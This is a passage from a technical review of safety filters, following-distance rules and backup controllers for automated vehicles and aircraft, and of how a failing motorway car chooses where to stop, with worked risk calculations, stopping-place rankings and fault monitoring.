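where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The inequality allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it must not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the set. A safety filter takes the input that the ordinary driving software requests and replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the inequality. If the requested input already satisfies it, nothing changes.

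The obvious function h = d fails for the braking car. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so no choice of acceleration can rescue the inequality when the car is one metre from the wall. Subtracting the stopping distance works:

h = d − vρ − v²/(2b)

If the obstacle is stationary, ḣ = −v − u(ρ + v/b), and rearranging the inequality gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ (γh − v) / (ρ + v/b)

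With the same car at 30 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the filter enforces these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 187.5 m | 60 m | +3.75 m/s² |
| 157.5 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 137.5 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 127.5 m | 0 | −3.75 m/s² |
| 100 m | −27.5 m | −7.2 m/s² |

The filter first stops the car from accelerating and then makes it brake progressively harder. On the boundary of the set, it requires braking at 3.75 m/s², which is within the brakes' limit of 4 m/s². In the last row, the car is already outside the set and the required braking exceeds that limit. The guarantee no longer applies, so the filter can only brake as hard as possible.

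The calculation is fast enough to repeat hundreds of times a second, but someone first has to find a suitable h. Gacsi and colleagues call this a hard problem when the inputs have limits, as braking always does.

Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, tested a filter of this kind on a full-size car. On a closed track, a driver deliberately tried to steer out of a 3.5-metre-wide virtual lane, which he could not see, at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The filter checked his steering 200 times a second. The combinations of sideways position and heading that h permitted formed an ellipse well inside the exact limits. The car's state sometimes went slightly outside the ellipse, but the car, which was 1.8 metres wide, never left the lane, and its sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s². The highest speed was only a third of that in the motorway example. According to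 the paper, faster driving would require a model that includes the tyres and the flexibility of the steering.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a real road the obstacle ahead is often another car, and the safe distance depends on how hard that car might brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper points out that no car can make itself absolutely safe, since a car in the middle lane with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

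For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and d_min is zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only b_min. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, it reduces to the stopping-distance formula and again gives 127.5 metres. If the car ahead is also travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the distance is about 71 metres.

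When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time ρ, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The proof that the rear car never hits the car ahead covers each dangerous episode separately. Each episode starts at exactly the safe distance, which is long enough for the prescribed response to prevent a collision.

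RSS also avoids the conflict between rules 1 and 2 in the draft for the driverless car, where one required hard braking and the other forbade it because of a tailgater. Under RSS, the rear driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the front car has no duty to brake gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that requiring a front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind would bring such contradictions back. Without such a requirement, the car can calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one.

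But a driver can be injured in a crash without being responsible for it. Suppose a driverless car and the car behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s when the driverless car brakes to a stop. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, that driver needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. Someone following one second behind has only 30 metres, and will hit the driverless car even though it complied with RSS.

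### Safe because a known stop would work

Backup-controller methods ask whether one particular manoeuvre, chosen in advance, would succeed from the current state. The designer specifies the manoeuvre and a small *backup set* in which the machine can certainly remain, such as standing still. Singletary and colleagues then define a new safety function:

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

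Here, φ(θ, x) is the state the machine would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and h_b is zero or positive inside the backup set. If h_I(x) ≥ 0, the machine meets the specification throughout the manoeuvre and is in the backup set after T seconds. The computer finds φ by simulating the manoeuvre, so it needs no grid covering every possible state.

For the car at 30 m/s, the manoeuvre could be braking at 4 m/s² until it stops, which takes 8 seconds including the reaction time. With d = 127.5 metres, the simulated car stops just short of the obstacle and h_I = 0. If the designer set T to only 5 seconds, the car would still be moving at the end and the state would not count as safe, even on an empty road. A longer T enlarges the set but lengthens the simulation.

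The safe set depends on the fallback state. If the specification allows a stop in the lane, the car needs enough clear road ahead. If it allows only a stop on the hard shoulder, the car must also steer across and confirm that the shoulder is clear. A car that has enough clear road ahead but whose damaged sensors cannot check the shoulder is therefore in the safe set for a lane stop but not for a shoulder stop. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that the controller that brings the machine to the backup set can differ from the one that keeps it there, which suits a vehicle that pulls over and then applies its parking brake.

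A vehicle can keep moving in its fallback state. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, uses an "invariably safe" state, one that remains safe indefinitely. On a motorway, this can mean following the vehicle ahead using a cruise controller that its designers have proved correct. A car with badly damaged forward sensors would probably be unable to do this.

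The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that computing sets of states that remain safe indefinitely is usually too slow for a moving vehicle. It describes work by Pek and Althoff that instead repeatedly verifies that the car has a valid trajectory to a safe state within a limited time.

Singletary and colleagues tested a backup-controller system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. Their backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails mixed the pilot's command with the backup command:

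u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

λ is close to zero far inside the set, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the boundary, where Guardrails has full control. The constant β sets how abruptly control passes between them.

Over five flights with 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others he flew toward a virtual boundary and, once the aircraft had turned parallel to it, kept trying to bank across it. The aircraft stayed within every altitude limit and boundary. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft using a simplified eight-variable model, although the tests involved no other aircraft, equipment faults or obstacles that the system had to detect for itself.

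### Errors in the model

All these calculations assume that the machine behaves as its model predicts. If the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, it needs about 144 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so it hits the obstacle even though the calculation was correct for the assumed braking rate.

In the F-16 tests, the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit on the forces acting on the pilot by fractions of a g. The team had enforced this limit only by capping the command, assuming that the aircraft would follow it with a smooth delay and never overshoot, but the real controls were more complicated. The team suggests adding a margin to the command limit or using a more detailed model.

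Both remedies have some support. In the delivery-robot experiment, the learned safety value occasionally dropped just below zero, but the robot hit nothing because the designers had left a buffer between the learned boundary and the obstacles. The conservative ellipse provided a similar buffer in the lane-keeping tests. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) improved the model by including the steering delay, which restored the formal guarantee for lane keeping, though they compared the methods only in simulation.

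A margin works only if it is larger than the actual error. This is hardest to ensure near the limits of the tyres, where a small change in steering or grip can have a large effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025) notes that earlier work on cars covered simple driving and left these conditions out. It reports a test of its controller on a real car in a figure-eight manoeuvre. A car that has to brake and swerve towards the shoulder on a wet road may well be near these limits.

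### Hidden objects and other drivers

The formulas require d, which a car has to measure. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from the reading. For example, if a reading of 100 metres may be up to 5 metres too long, the car should use 95 metres, which lowers its maximum safe speed from 26.3 to 25.6 m/s. Subtracting the error doesn't help when the sensors miss an object entirely.

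*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) built h directly from live camera images for a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a 3-by-3-metre test area. Both robots avoided obstacles that people moved around, although the humanoid's h briefly became negative. The experiment shows that a robot can update its safety set as the scene changes, but it still depends on the software that picks out the obstacles.

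Areas that the sensors cannot see are easier to handle, because the car knows where they are. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car follows its preferred plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, wherever other road users could be by then. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the previous step. This guarantees safety if the car starts in a safe state and always accounts for everywhere others could be.

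At the hidden pedestrian crossing, the stopping formula limits "adequate speed" to 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h, if the car can see only 10 metres of road ahead and nobody could step into that stretch. The limit would be lower if pedestrians could enter it while the car brakes.

As the last condition shows, whether a state counts as safe depends heavily on assumptions about other people. A car that prepared for everything they could physically do could never drive in traffic, so designers usually assume that others obey at least some of the rules. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* also limits its predictions this way. According to the review of contingency planning, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when others break the rules.

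*LEAP-CBF* (2026) reports a test in which such an assumption failed. A four-legged robot had to pass four waypoints while a small drone randomly turned towards it. In the training model, the drone kept a constant speed and heading. In one run, the robot collided with the drone when using a Hamilton–Jacobi filter and avoided it when using a newer filter designed for uncertain behaviour.

Reacting quickly can make up for some bad predictions. In *Layered Safety* (2026), researchers rolled up to three balls at a four-legged robot. A filter that planned ahead updated too slowly for the moving balls, while a faster filter did not look far ahead or account for the limits on what the robot could do. Using both gave the highest success rate in every experiment. A motorway car gains less from faster reactions, because even an instant reaction would only cut its stopping distance from 127.5 metres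 to 112.5.

### Excessive caution

Each remedy so far makes the safe set smaller, and a machine with a very small set may be of little use. In the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, assuming that the car in front can brake infinitely hard raises the following distance at 30 m/s from 71 to 127.5 metres, and the car behind then treats all moving traffic as if it were stationary. The researchers want regulators to choose the braking and reaction figures, because every driver relies on assumptions about the others. This seems right to the extent that the figures determine who bears which risk, but a regulator also needs data on how people brake.

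A poor method can make a vehicle more cautious without making it safer. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared safety filters in 1,000 simulated races each. With a filter trained only to avoid collisions, the car was safe in 98.2% of races but averaged one overtake per race, often because it stayed stuck behind a slower opponent. With a new filter that also took the goal into account, it was safe in 98.0% of races and averaged 9.63 overtakes. Including the goal does not always work this well, since the car was safe in only 56.8% of races with an older method of doing so.

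In the F-16 tests, Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to. A better backup manoeuvre would help with both problems. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) instead enlarges the safe set while the machine is running.

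A well-chosen safety set can permit bolder behaviour than ordinary control. When a car brakes with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on dry road, the uneven forces turn it. Braking both sides equally prevents this but lengthens the stop. In simulations, Gacsi and colleagues let the car turn and slide a little within fixed bounds, which allowed harder braking.

For the motorway car, the barrier function has the opposite weakness because h does not include traffic approaching from behind. Once the car has stopped in its lane, v = 0 and h = d, so it counts as safe under the formula for as long as it stays there.

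## Choosing where a failing road vehicle should stop

Designers choosing where the motorway car should stop also have to consider what can happen after it stops. Another vehicle may hit it, and the longer it waits for help, the more likely this becomes. Safer places usually take more driving to reach, and the car has to do that driving with faulty equipment.

### The candidates

| Stopping place | What the vehicle must do | Main danger once it has stopped |
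|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brake without steering | Traffic from behind; on a bend, the vehicle may also leave its lane |
| Its own lane | Brake and follow the lane | Traffic from behind |
| Hard shoulder | Cross to the edge and find a free stretch | Vehicles that stray out of the nearest lane |
| Refuge area beside the road | Reach the next one and find a free space | Traffic is further away but still close |
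| Next exit | Drive on and leave the motorway | Depends on where it finds a space |
| Car park, service area or depot | Complete something close to a normal trip | Very little |

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sorts the minimal risk manoeuvres of cars and other light vehicles into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. A traffic-lane stop is either a straight stop (type 1), in which the vehicle only brakes, or an in-lane stop (type 2), in which it also steers to stay in its lane. The road-shoulder stop is type 3. ISO's original proposal had five types, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. Driving on to an exit or a depot fits neither published class.

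Part 1 contains requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. ISO registered Part 2, on shoulder stops, as a new project in August 2024, and *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) still cites it as a draft. ISO therefore has no finished test procedure for the shoulder stop, which most engineers would prefer on a motorway.

A vehicle may switch from one type of stop to another during the manoeuvre. According to ISO, the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and the vehicle should keep looking for ways to reduce the risk until it has stopped. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot resume normal driving by itself. On these principles, a car that heads for the shoulder and finds a broken-down van there would stop in its lane instead. If its steering failed before it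 stopped, it could only brake straight ahead.

### When the lane is the right place

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper from an industry group, uses two broad categories. A vehicle should "park" outside the traffic lanes if it can still steer, brake, drive under power and detect what is around it well enough. Otherwise, it should "stop in path". The paper gives examples of circumstances that call for a stop in path:

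| Source of the problem | Examples |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Stop-and-go traffic keeps the vehicle from the roadside until its reserve power runs out |
| Mechanical parts | An axle breaks, or the steering or brakes do not carry out a command |
| Sensors and computers | Backup sensors contradict each other on a large scale, an insect swarm blinds several at once, or an attacker gets in and no countermeasure exists |
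| Power | The main supply fails and then the backup does too |
| Weather and road | A white-out, extreme rain, a flood, or a blocked road with no usable shoulder |
| Collision | The damaged vehicle cannot move out of traffic |

The weather entry is the least convincing. In a white-out, the drivers behind cannot see a stopped car either, and the paper does not compare that danger with the danger of driving slowly to the edge of the road. The list also doesn't settle what to do with the motorway car, which can steer, brake and accelerate but has lost part of its forward sensing, because its designers still have to decide whether it can detect its surroundings "well enough" to park.

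The consortium asks standards bodies for criteria on when a vehicle should give up on parking and stop in its path. It also wants every vehicle to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h should always have enough reserve power to brake to a standstill, and should be able to stay stopped without power.

### Ranking the places

Two categories are too few for choosing between a shoulder and a car park. In his Stanford article, Bryant Walker Smith proposed a longer hierarchy: stopping in place, in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park, and in front of a hospital emergency department. The best place depends on the reason for stopping. The hospital suits a passenger with chest pains, but for a car with a broken radar it is no better than any other parking space.

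BSI also ranks stopping places by risk, as summarised in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026). Designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed by laybys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane carries the highest. Designers adjust the ranking for the shape of the road, weather, traffic, passengers and cargo. These adjustments can matter more than the original order. A side road ranks as riskier than a hard shoulder, for instance, but a quiet side road may well be safer than a shoulder with lorries passing at 90 km/h.

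Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) because its equipment can degrade in many ways. If the shoulder were the only MRC, a car without steering could not reach it. Allowing only stops in the lane would make a car with a trivial fault stop in front of fast traffic unnecessarily. The researchers also link MRCs to the operational design domain (ODD), because engineers can limit their safety argument to the ODD only if the vehicle has a way to stay inside it, such as stopping.

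### Weighing the drive against the wait

A ranking of places leaves out the danger of getting to them. A simple selection rule includes it:

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute while stopped × minutes until recovery)

All the risks in this worked example are invented. Suppose pulling onto the shoulder gives the motorway car a 5×10⁻⁵ chance of a serious collision, and each minute stopped there adds 2×10⁻⁵. Driving to the next exit carries a 1.5×10⁻³ chance, because the car spends several kilometres in traffic with damaged sensors, but each minute parked there adds only 1×10⁻⁶.

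| Minutes until recovery | Shoulder, risk per million stops | Next exit, risk per million stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 1,510 |
| 30 | 650 | 1,530 |
| 76 | 1,570 | 1,576 |
| 120 | 2,450 | 1,620 |

The two totals are equal when

t = (1.5×10⁻³ − 5×10⁻⁵) / (2×10⁻⁵ − 1×10⁻⁶) ≈ 76 minutes

The car should take the shoulder if it expects help sooner than that and the exit if it expects to wait longer. This threshold is sensitive to the inputs. It drops to about 37 minutes if rain doubles the risk per minute on the shoulder, or if the exit is close enough to halve the risk of driving there.

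Because the risk grows in proportion to the wait, the average wait is enough to calculate it, but that average can differ a lot from the usual wait. If a recovery truck takes 30 minutes four times out of five and 5 hours the fifth time, the average is 84 minutes. The exit is then the better choice, even though the shoulder would have been better most of the time.

The same rule also applies to a stop in the lane. Suppose braking there carries a risk of only 10 per million, but each minute stopped in the lane adds 1,000 per million. After 30 minutes, the total is 30,010 per million, or about 3%. Standing on the shoulder for 30 minutes adds 600 per million. The car should therefore try to reach the shoulder unless the chance of a serious collision on the way exceeds 29,410 per million, or about 1 in 34.

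The draft rules required this car to stop in its lane whenever it could not confirm that the shoulder was clear. On these figures, it would be better for the car to slow down in its lane and keep looking for a usable stretch of shoulder. The case for stopping in the lane is stronger if the road operator can close the lane within a minute or two, or if somebody might be standing beside a broken-down car on the shoulder.

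### Faults that remove options

A fault can rule out stopping places that are too far away. *Vehicle anomalous-condition response during autonomous driving* (Maus, Srinivasan and Kotte, 2022), a Ford patent, describes a way to handle this for a car on a motorway. While driving, the car keeps a list of possible manoeuvres and updates the distance to the end of each one. For the shoulder, this is the distance to the nearest stretch without roadworks, pedestrians or stopped vehicles. Each manoeuvre also has a risk score. One version uses the letters of the car industry's hazard ratings, from QM (lowest) through A to D. When a fault occurs, the car looks up the distance limit for that fault, discards every manoeuvre that exceeds it, and picks the remaining one with the lowest risk score.

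The table shows how three of the patent's limits work. The last column assumes the car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² in a gentle stop and 9 m/s² in a hard one.

| Manoeuvre | Score | Main battery fails (limit 400 m) | Sensor-cleaning equipment fails (limit 10 km) | Frontal impact is imminent (limit 75 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently in the lane | B | Possible | Possible | Too far (150 m) |
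| Brake hard in the lane | C | Possible | Possible | **Chosen** (50 m) |
| Stop in the adjacent lane | B | Possible | Possible | Too far |
| Stop on the shoulder | A | **Chosen** | Possible | Too far |
| Leave the motorway | QM | Too far | **Chosen** | Too far |

The method is easy to check because its limits come from physical causes. The backup battery holds enough energy for 400 metres, and 10 kilometres is the shortest distance over which dirt could make an uncleaned sensor unreliable. However, the score does not include waiting time, so the car would choose the same place whether help was ten minutes or three hours away.

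Distance limits also cannot represent every fault, and the patent gives no examples of limits for steering or brakes. A car that cannot steer may have enough power to reach a free shoulder 200 metres ahead, but it cannot pull onto it. The car needs a separate check of which equipment each manoeuvre requires. If the steering fails completely, only the straight stop remains available, and on a bend it takes the car out of its lane.

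If a brake fault halves a car's braking force, so that it slows at only 2 m/s², the car needs 225 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It can no longer brake hard, but it may still be able to reach the shoulder. The shoulder may even become a more attractive choice, since the car has to travel a long way anyway and can use that distance to move out of the traffic. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium would have a vehicle stop in its path whenever an actuator fails to carry out its command and the countermeasures have not helped. This seems too strict for partly failed brakes.

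Partial loss of sensing, the fault in the motorway example, has no natural cut-off distance. The car can see as well after 500 metres as after 50, but every extra metre adds to the risk of a collision. This fault should therefore be counted as a risk per kilometre in the manoeuvre part of the selection rule, not listed in a table of limits.

### Evidence on the hard shoulder

England has motorways with and without permanent hard shoulders, which allows a rough comparison. On its "smart" motorways, traffic uses the shoulder as a lane either all the time or when the road is busy. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors the company that runs England's main roads, reports that company's findings for 2016 to 2020. The rate of people killed or seriously injured was lower on smart motorways than on conventional ones, but a collision with a stopped vehicle in a live lane was more likely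 on smart motorways without a permanent shoulder than on motorways with one.

The casualty rate covers all collisions, and most trips involve no breakdown. It suggests that a motorway without a shoulder can still be comparatively safe overall, perhaps because smart motorways differ in other ways, such as their variable speed limits. For a car that has already failed, the finding about stopped vehicles matters more, and it favours having a shoulder.

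Vehicles stopped on the hard shoulder still get hit. According to *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), lorries that crash into protective vehicles on the hard shoulder are a major cause of death among German road workers. Protective vehicles are meant to be noticed, so an ordinary car with its hazard lights on has no obvious advantage over them. But roadworks crews spend whole shifts on the shoulder, so they are exposed for far longer than a car that waits there for half an hour.

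The shoulder may also be occupied. In their hazard analysis for a roadworks vehicle that works on the shoulder, Stolte and colleagues assumed that it would meet an obstacle there, such as a stopped car, about once a week. This expert estimate suggests that a car that needs one free stretch of shoulder would usually find it, at least in good weather.

Official advice to human drivers ranks the shoulder below places built for stopping. The British Highway Code, as quoted in a Cemex UK newsletter, says the safest place to stop is one designed for parking, which on a motorway means a service area. In a UK government consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the new rule on places of relative safety, but their agreement does not show how much risk the advice avoids.

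The selection rule requires a rate per minute of standing still, which none of these findings provides. To estimate one, a road operator would need to know how many vehicles stop on the shoulder, how long they stay there, and how many are hit. Until someone publishes these figures for the road in question, a designer can defend preferring the shoulder to the lane much better than any particular switching time between the shoulder and the next exit.

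### Refuge lanes and safe harbours

Road builders can add better places to stop. García and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de València compared the hard shoulder with two alternatives. An *emergency refuge lane* is a row of parking slots on the far side of the shoulder, similar to the emergency areas on English motorways but with room for several vehicles. A *safe harbour* is a small car park at a motorway junction, typically between the exit and entry ramps and separated from the main road by a barrier. They regard the shoulder as the riskiest of the three but the easiest to reach, and the safe harbour as the safest but the hardest to reach.

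A driving test with an Audi Q2, a Volkswagen Tiguan and a BMW 3 Series GT measured how long a slot in a refuge lane must be. Each car's owner drove along a strip 2.5 metres wide, representing the shoulder, then steered past a parked car and stopped in front of it in a lane 2.7 metres wide. Each owner did this ten times at each of three speeds, 10, 20 and 30 km/h, for 90 stops in all. The required slot length was the sum of the car's length, the gap between it and the parked car, and the extra distance it would have needed to centre itself in the lane.

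The average length needed ranged from 9.8 metres for the Audi at 10 km/h to 12.9 metres for the BMW at 30 km/h. The researchers set the minimum slot length at 13 metres, barely more than the longest average. The BMW's results at 30 km/h had a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres, so if they were roughly normally distributed, more than 40% of its stops would have needed a longer slot. A slot of about 14.5 metres would have covered 95% of the stops by each of the three cars. The tests used a healthy human driver and cars without faults. García and colleagues note that a car with serious sensor faults may need more room, and they advise longer vehicles to arrive a little more slowly.

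The work on safe harbours was a calculation whose main result is the number of parking spaces that fit between a junction's ramps. In an example junction, the points where the ramps separate from the main road are 150 metres apart, and the ramps have a radius of 50 metres. The curves of the ramps use up 60 metres, and vehicles need another 45 to slow down and speed up, which leaves 45 metres for parking. Cars parked at an angle of 60 degrees take up 2.9 metres each, so 15 fit on each side of the aisle.

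| Distance between ramps | Spaces with 50 m ramp radii | Spaces with 100 m ramp radii |
|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 12 | 0 |
| 150 m | 30 | 12 |
| 200 m | 64 | 46 |
| 250 m | 100 | 80 |

For simplicity, the formula leaves out the curves into and out of the parking aisle. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers allow 25 metres for them. If that length is also taken from the row of spaces, the example has room for 12 spaces instead of 30, so the figures for short junctions are best read as upper limits. Many countries' design rules also forbid extra access points along a ramp, so some of these car parks couldn't be built unless the rules changed.

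Nobody knows how many stopping spaces automated vehicles will need. Equipment faults affect one car at a time, but a snowstorm can push every automated vehicle on a road out of its ODD within minutes. García and colleagues expect the vehicles to move onto the shoulder in such weather and drive along it very slowly until they find a free space. If the spaces are full, the vehicles will end up parked on the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin likewise warn that several vehicles from one fleet might have to stop at once and find too little room on the shoulder.

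The spacing of refuge lanes matters as much as their capacity. Suppose they are 1,600 metres apart (an invented figure) and a car with a failed main battery can travel 400 metres, as in the Ford patent. If the battery fails at a random point, the car can reach a free refuge lane only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it needs the shoulder, which is why García and colleagues treat the three kinds of place as complementary.

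### Whose risk counts

The risk score in the Ford patent covers only the occupants of the car. If a delivery vehicle has nobody on board, every option scores zero, so blocking a motorway lane scores the same as stopping in a car park. With passengers, the score favours long drives to a comfortable place, because the bodywork protects them if the car hits a motorcyclist on the way, and the motorcyclist's injuries are not counted.

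The driver who runs into a stopped car may be hurt as badly as the people in it. Recovery workers face a danger that passengers often don't, because they work on foot beside the traffic. Suppose a worker in the earlier example needs 20 minutes at the car, at the same risk per minute as the occupants. This adds 400 per million to the total risk on the shoulder but 20 per million at the exit. The exit is then the better choice if the wait is longer than about 56 minutes, instead of 76.

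A stopped car can endanger other people by blocking the road. ISO defines the road shoulder partly as space for emergency vehicles to get past a traffic jam, so a car that stops there may delay an ambulance. BSI's definition of a minimal risk condition refers to "a collision or other loss", which is broad enough to include such a delay. If the car stops in a live lane, a queue may form behind it, and other drivers may run into the end of the queue.

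A fair calculation would add up the expected harm to everyone inside and outside the car. The main objection is that passengers might refuse to use a vehicle that puts them at more risk to protect strangers. The interests of the two groups usually conflict little, because a collision with a stopped car endangers the people in both vehicles. They conflict most when one option is a long drive with poor sensing, and in that case the choice should not be based on the occupants' interests alone.

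### Roads with nowhere acceptable to stop

On some roads, even the best available stop is too dangerous. A long tunnel or a bridge may have no shoulder, and Kröger and Brettin point out that stopping on an ordinary hard shoulder can also exceed the accepted level of risk. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car there and moving it, when neither is acceptably safe. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the ODD should exclude such roads, even if the ADS can drive on them well, so that the car never has to begin a fallback where it has no acceptable place to stop.

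Applied strictly, this would rule out a great many roads because of events that rarely happen there. Kröger and Brettin also describe a different test from Gyllenhammar and colleagues, based on how often the vehicle performs a fallback, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. One way to combine the three is to multiply the chance of a fallback on a stretch of road by the total risk of the stop.

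For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s spends 67 seconds in a 2-kilometre tunnel. If it needs a fallback once in 5,000 hours of driving, the chance that one begins in the tunnel is about 4 in a million. Using the invented figures from earlier, a 20-minute stop in the lane has a 2% risk of a serious collision. The risk of a serious collision from such a stop is therefore about 1 in 13 million per trip through the tunnel, which may well be lower than the risk of a detour on smaller roads.

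This calculation assumes that fallbacks are equally likely everywhere. That assumption fits a sensor wearing out, but often doesn't fit weather. If a bridge without a shoulder is also the foggiest part of the route, the car is most likely to leave its ODD where it has nowhere to pull over. If fog made a fallback a thousand times more likely, the risk on a bridge as long as the tunnel would be about 1 in 13,000 per crossing. It makes sense to exclude such a bridge from the ODD when fog is forecast and include it on clear days.

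Designers can also increase how far the car can drive after a failure. If its main power fails in the middle of a 2-kilometre tunnel, a backup battery that lasts 400 metres will leave it stranded inside. A battery that lasts 2.5 kilometres can get it out from any point in the tunnel, provided that the steering, brakes and sensors still work. The backup systems of any vehicle using a route therefore need enough range to cover the longest stretch without a stopping place.

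## Detecting the need to stop and carrying out the stop

The motorway car has to detect its fault, choose a response and reach the hard shoulder. A successful stop takes about 20 seconds. In the timeline below, a fault has cut the car's forward sensing range to 100 metres, and the car is in the lane next to the shoulder. The times are invented but are based on the same half-second reaction time and 4 m/s² emergency braking as before.

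| Time | Distance | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 30 m/s | The fault occurs |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 30 m/s | The monitor receives its third bad reading in a row and reports the fault |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 30 m/s | The car begins braking at 4 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 41 m | 26.3 m/s | The car can again stop within its sensing range, so it brakes more gently |
| 4.6 s | 114 m | 20 m/s | The ADS has found a free stretch of shoulder and starts to steer across |
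| 9.6 s | 214 m | 20 m/s | The car is on the shoulder and starts its final braking |
| 19.6 s | 314 m | 0 | The car stands still with its hazard lights and parking brake on |

The hard braking lasts less than a second and slows the car by only 3.7 m/s. If a driver behind brakes just as hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by less than 6 metres during this phase, compared with 45 metres if the car brakes to a standstill in its lane.

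### What can trigger a stop

Kröger and Brettin sort 27 reasons for starting a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) into three groups. Their list does not cover detection, so the last two columns here are inferences.

| Group | Reasons | Signs a monitor can use | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures within the ODD (17 reasons) | Crash damage; faults in hardware, software or power; interference by occupants; loss of the radio link or traffic management system; sudden ice, fog, flooding, debris or roadworks | Low voltage, missing messages, failed self-tests, wheel slip | A sensor that sends plausible but wrong data |
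| ODD limits (4) | Continuing would break traffic rules; no driver takes over at the edge of the ODD; the sensors give no reliable information; markings or signals are wrong | Map position, measured visibility, disagreement between map and sensors | A limit that no sensor measures |
| Events the design did not foresee (6) | Temporary outside instructions; hazards that engineers overlooked or underestimated; extremely unlikely combinations; changes that no update covers; misbehaving occupants | Disagreement between sensors, or predictions that keep failing | Something new that looks familiar |

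The groups overlap. Fog is listed as a failure within the ODD, but for a car designed only for clear weather it is an ODD limit. The motorway car's fault fits both "hardware fault" and "no reliable information". The overlap is harmless if both entries lead to the same response, so anyone using the list in a specification should check that they do.

The simplest monitors check only whether a part is running. Bagschik and colleagues describe early research vehicles that did this with message counters and "heartbeats", regular signals from each sensor and program. The vehicles also used quality measures, such as how far the steering controller strayed from its target. A radar covered in slush can keep sending heartbeats on time, so only a quality measure would reveal the problem. For example, a monitor could check whether the radar has suddenly stopped detecting distant objects that the camera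 still detects.

Obstacle detectors based on machine learning are harder to monitor, because a missed object produces no error message. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a separate lidar detector that relies on geometry instead. It is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres (invented values). The detector will find an object 1.1 metres tall at 100 metres, but it can guarantee finding one 0.6 metres tall only within 50 metres. By the earlier stopping formula, a car relying on this detector to avoid the smaller object could drive at no more than about 18 m/s (65 km/h). The guarantee covers the existence of an obstacle, but not what kind of object it is.

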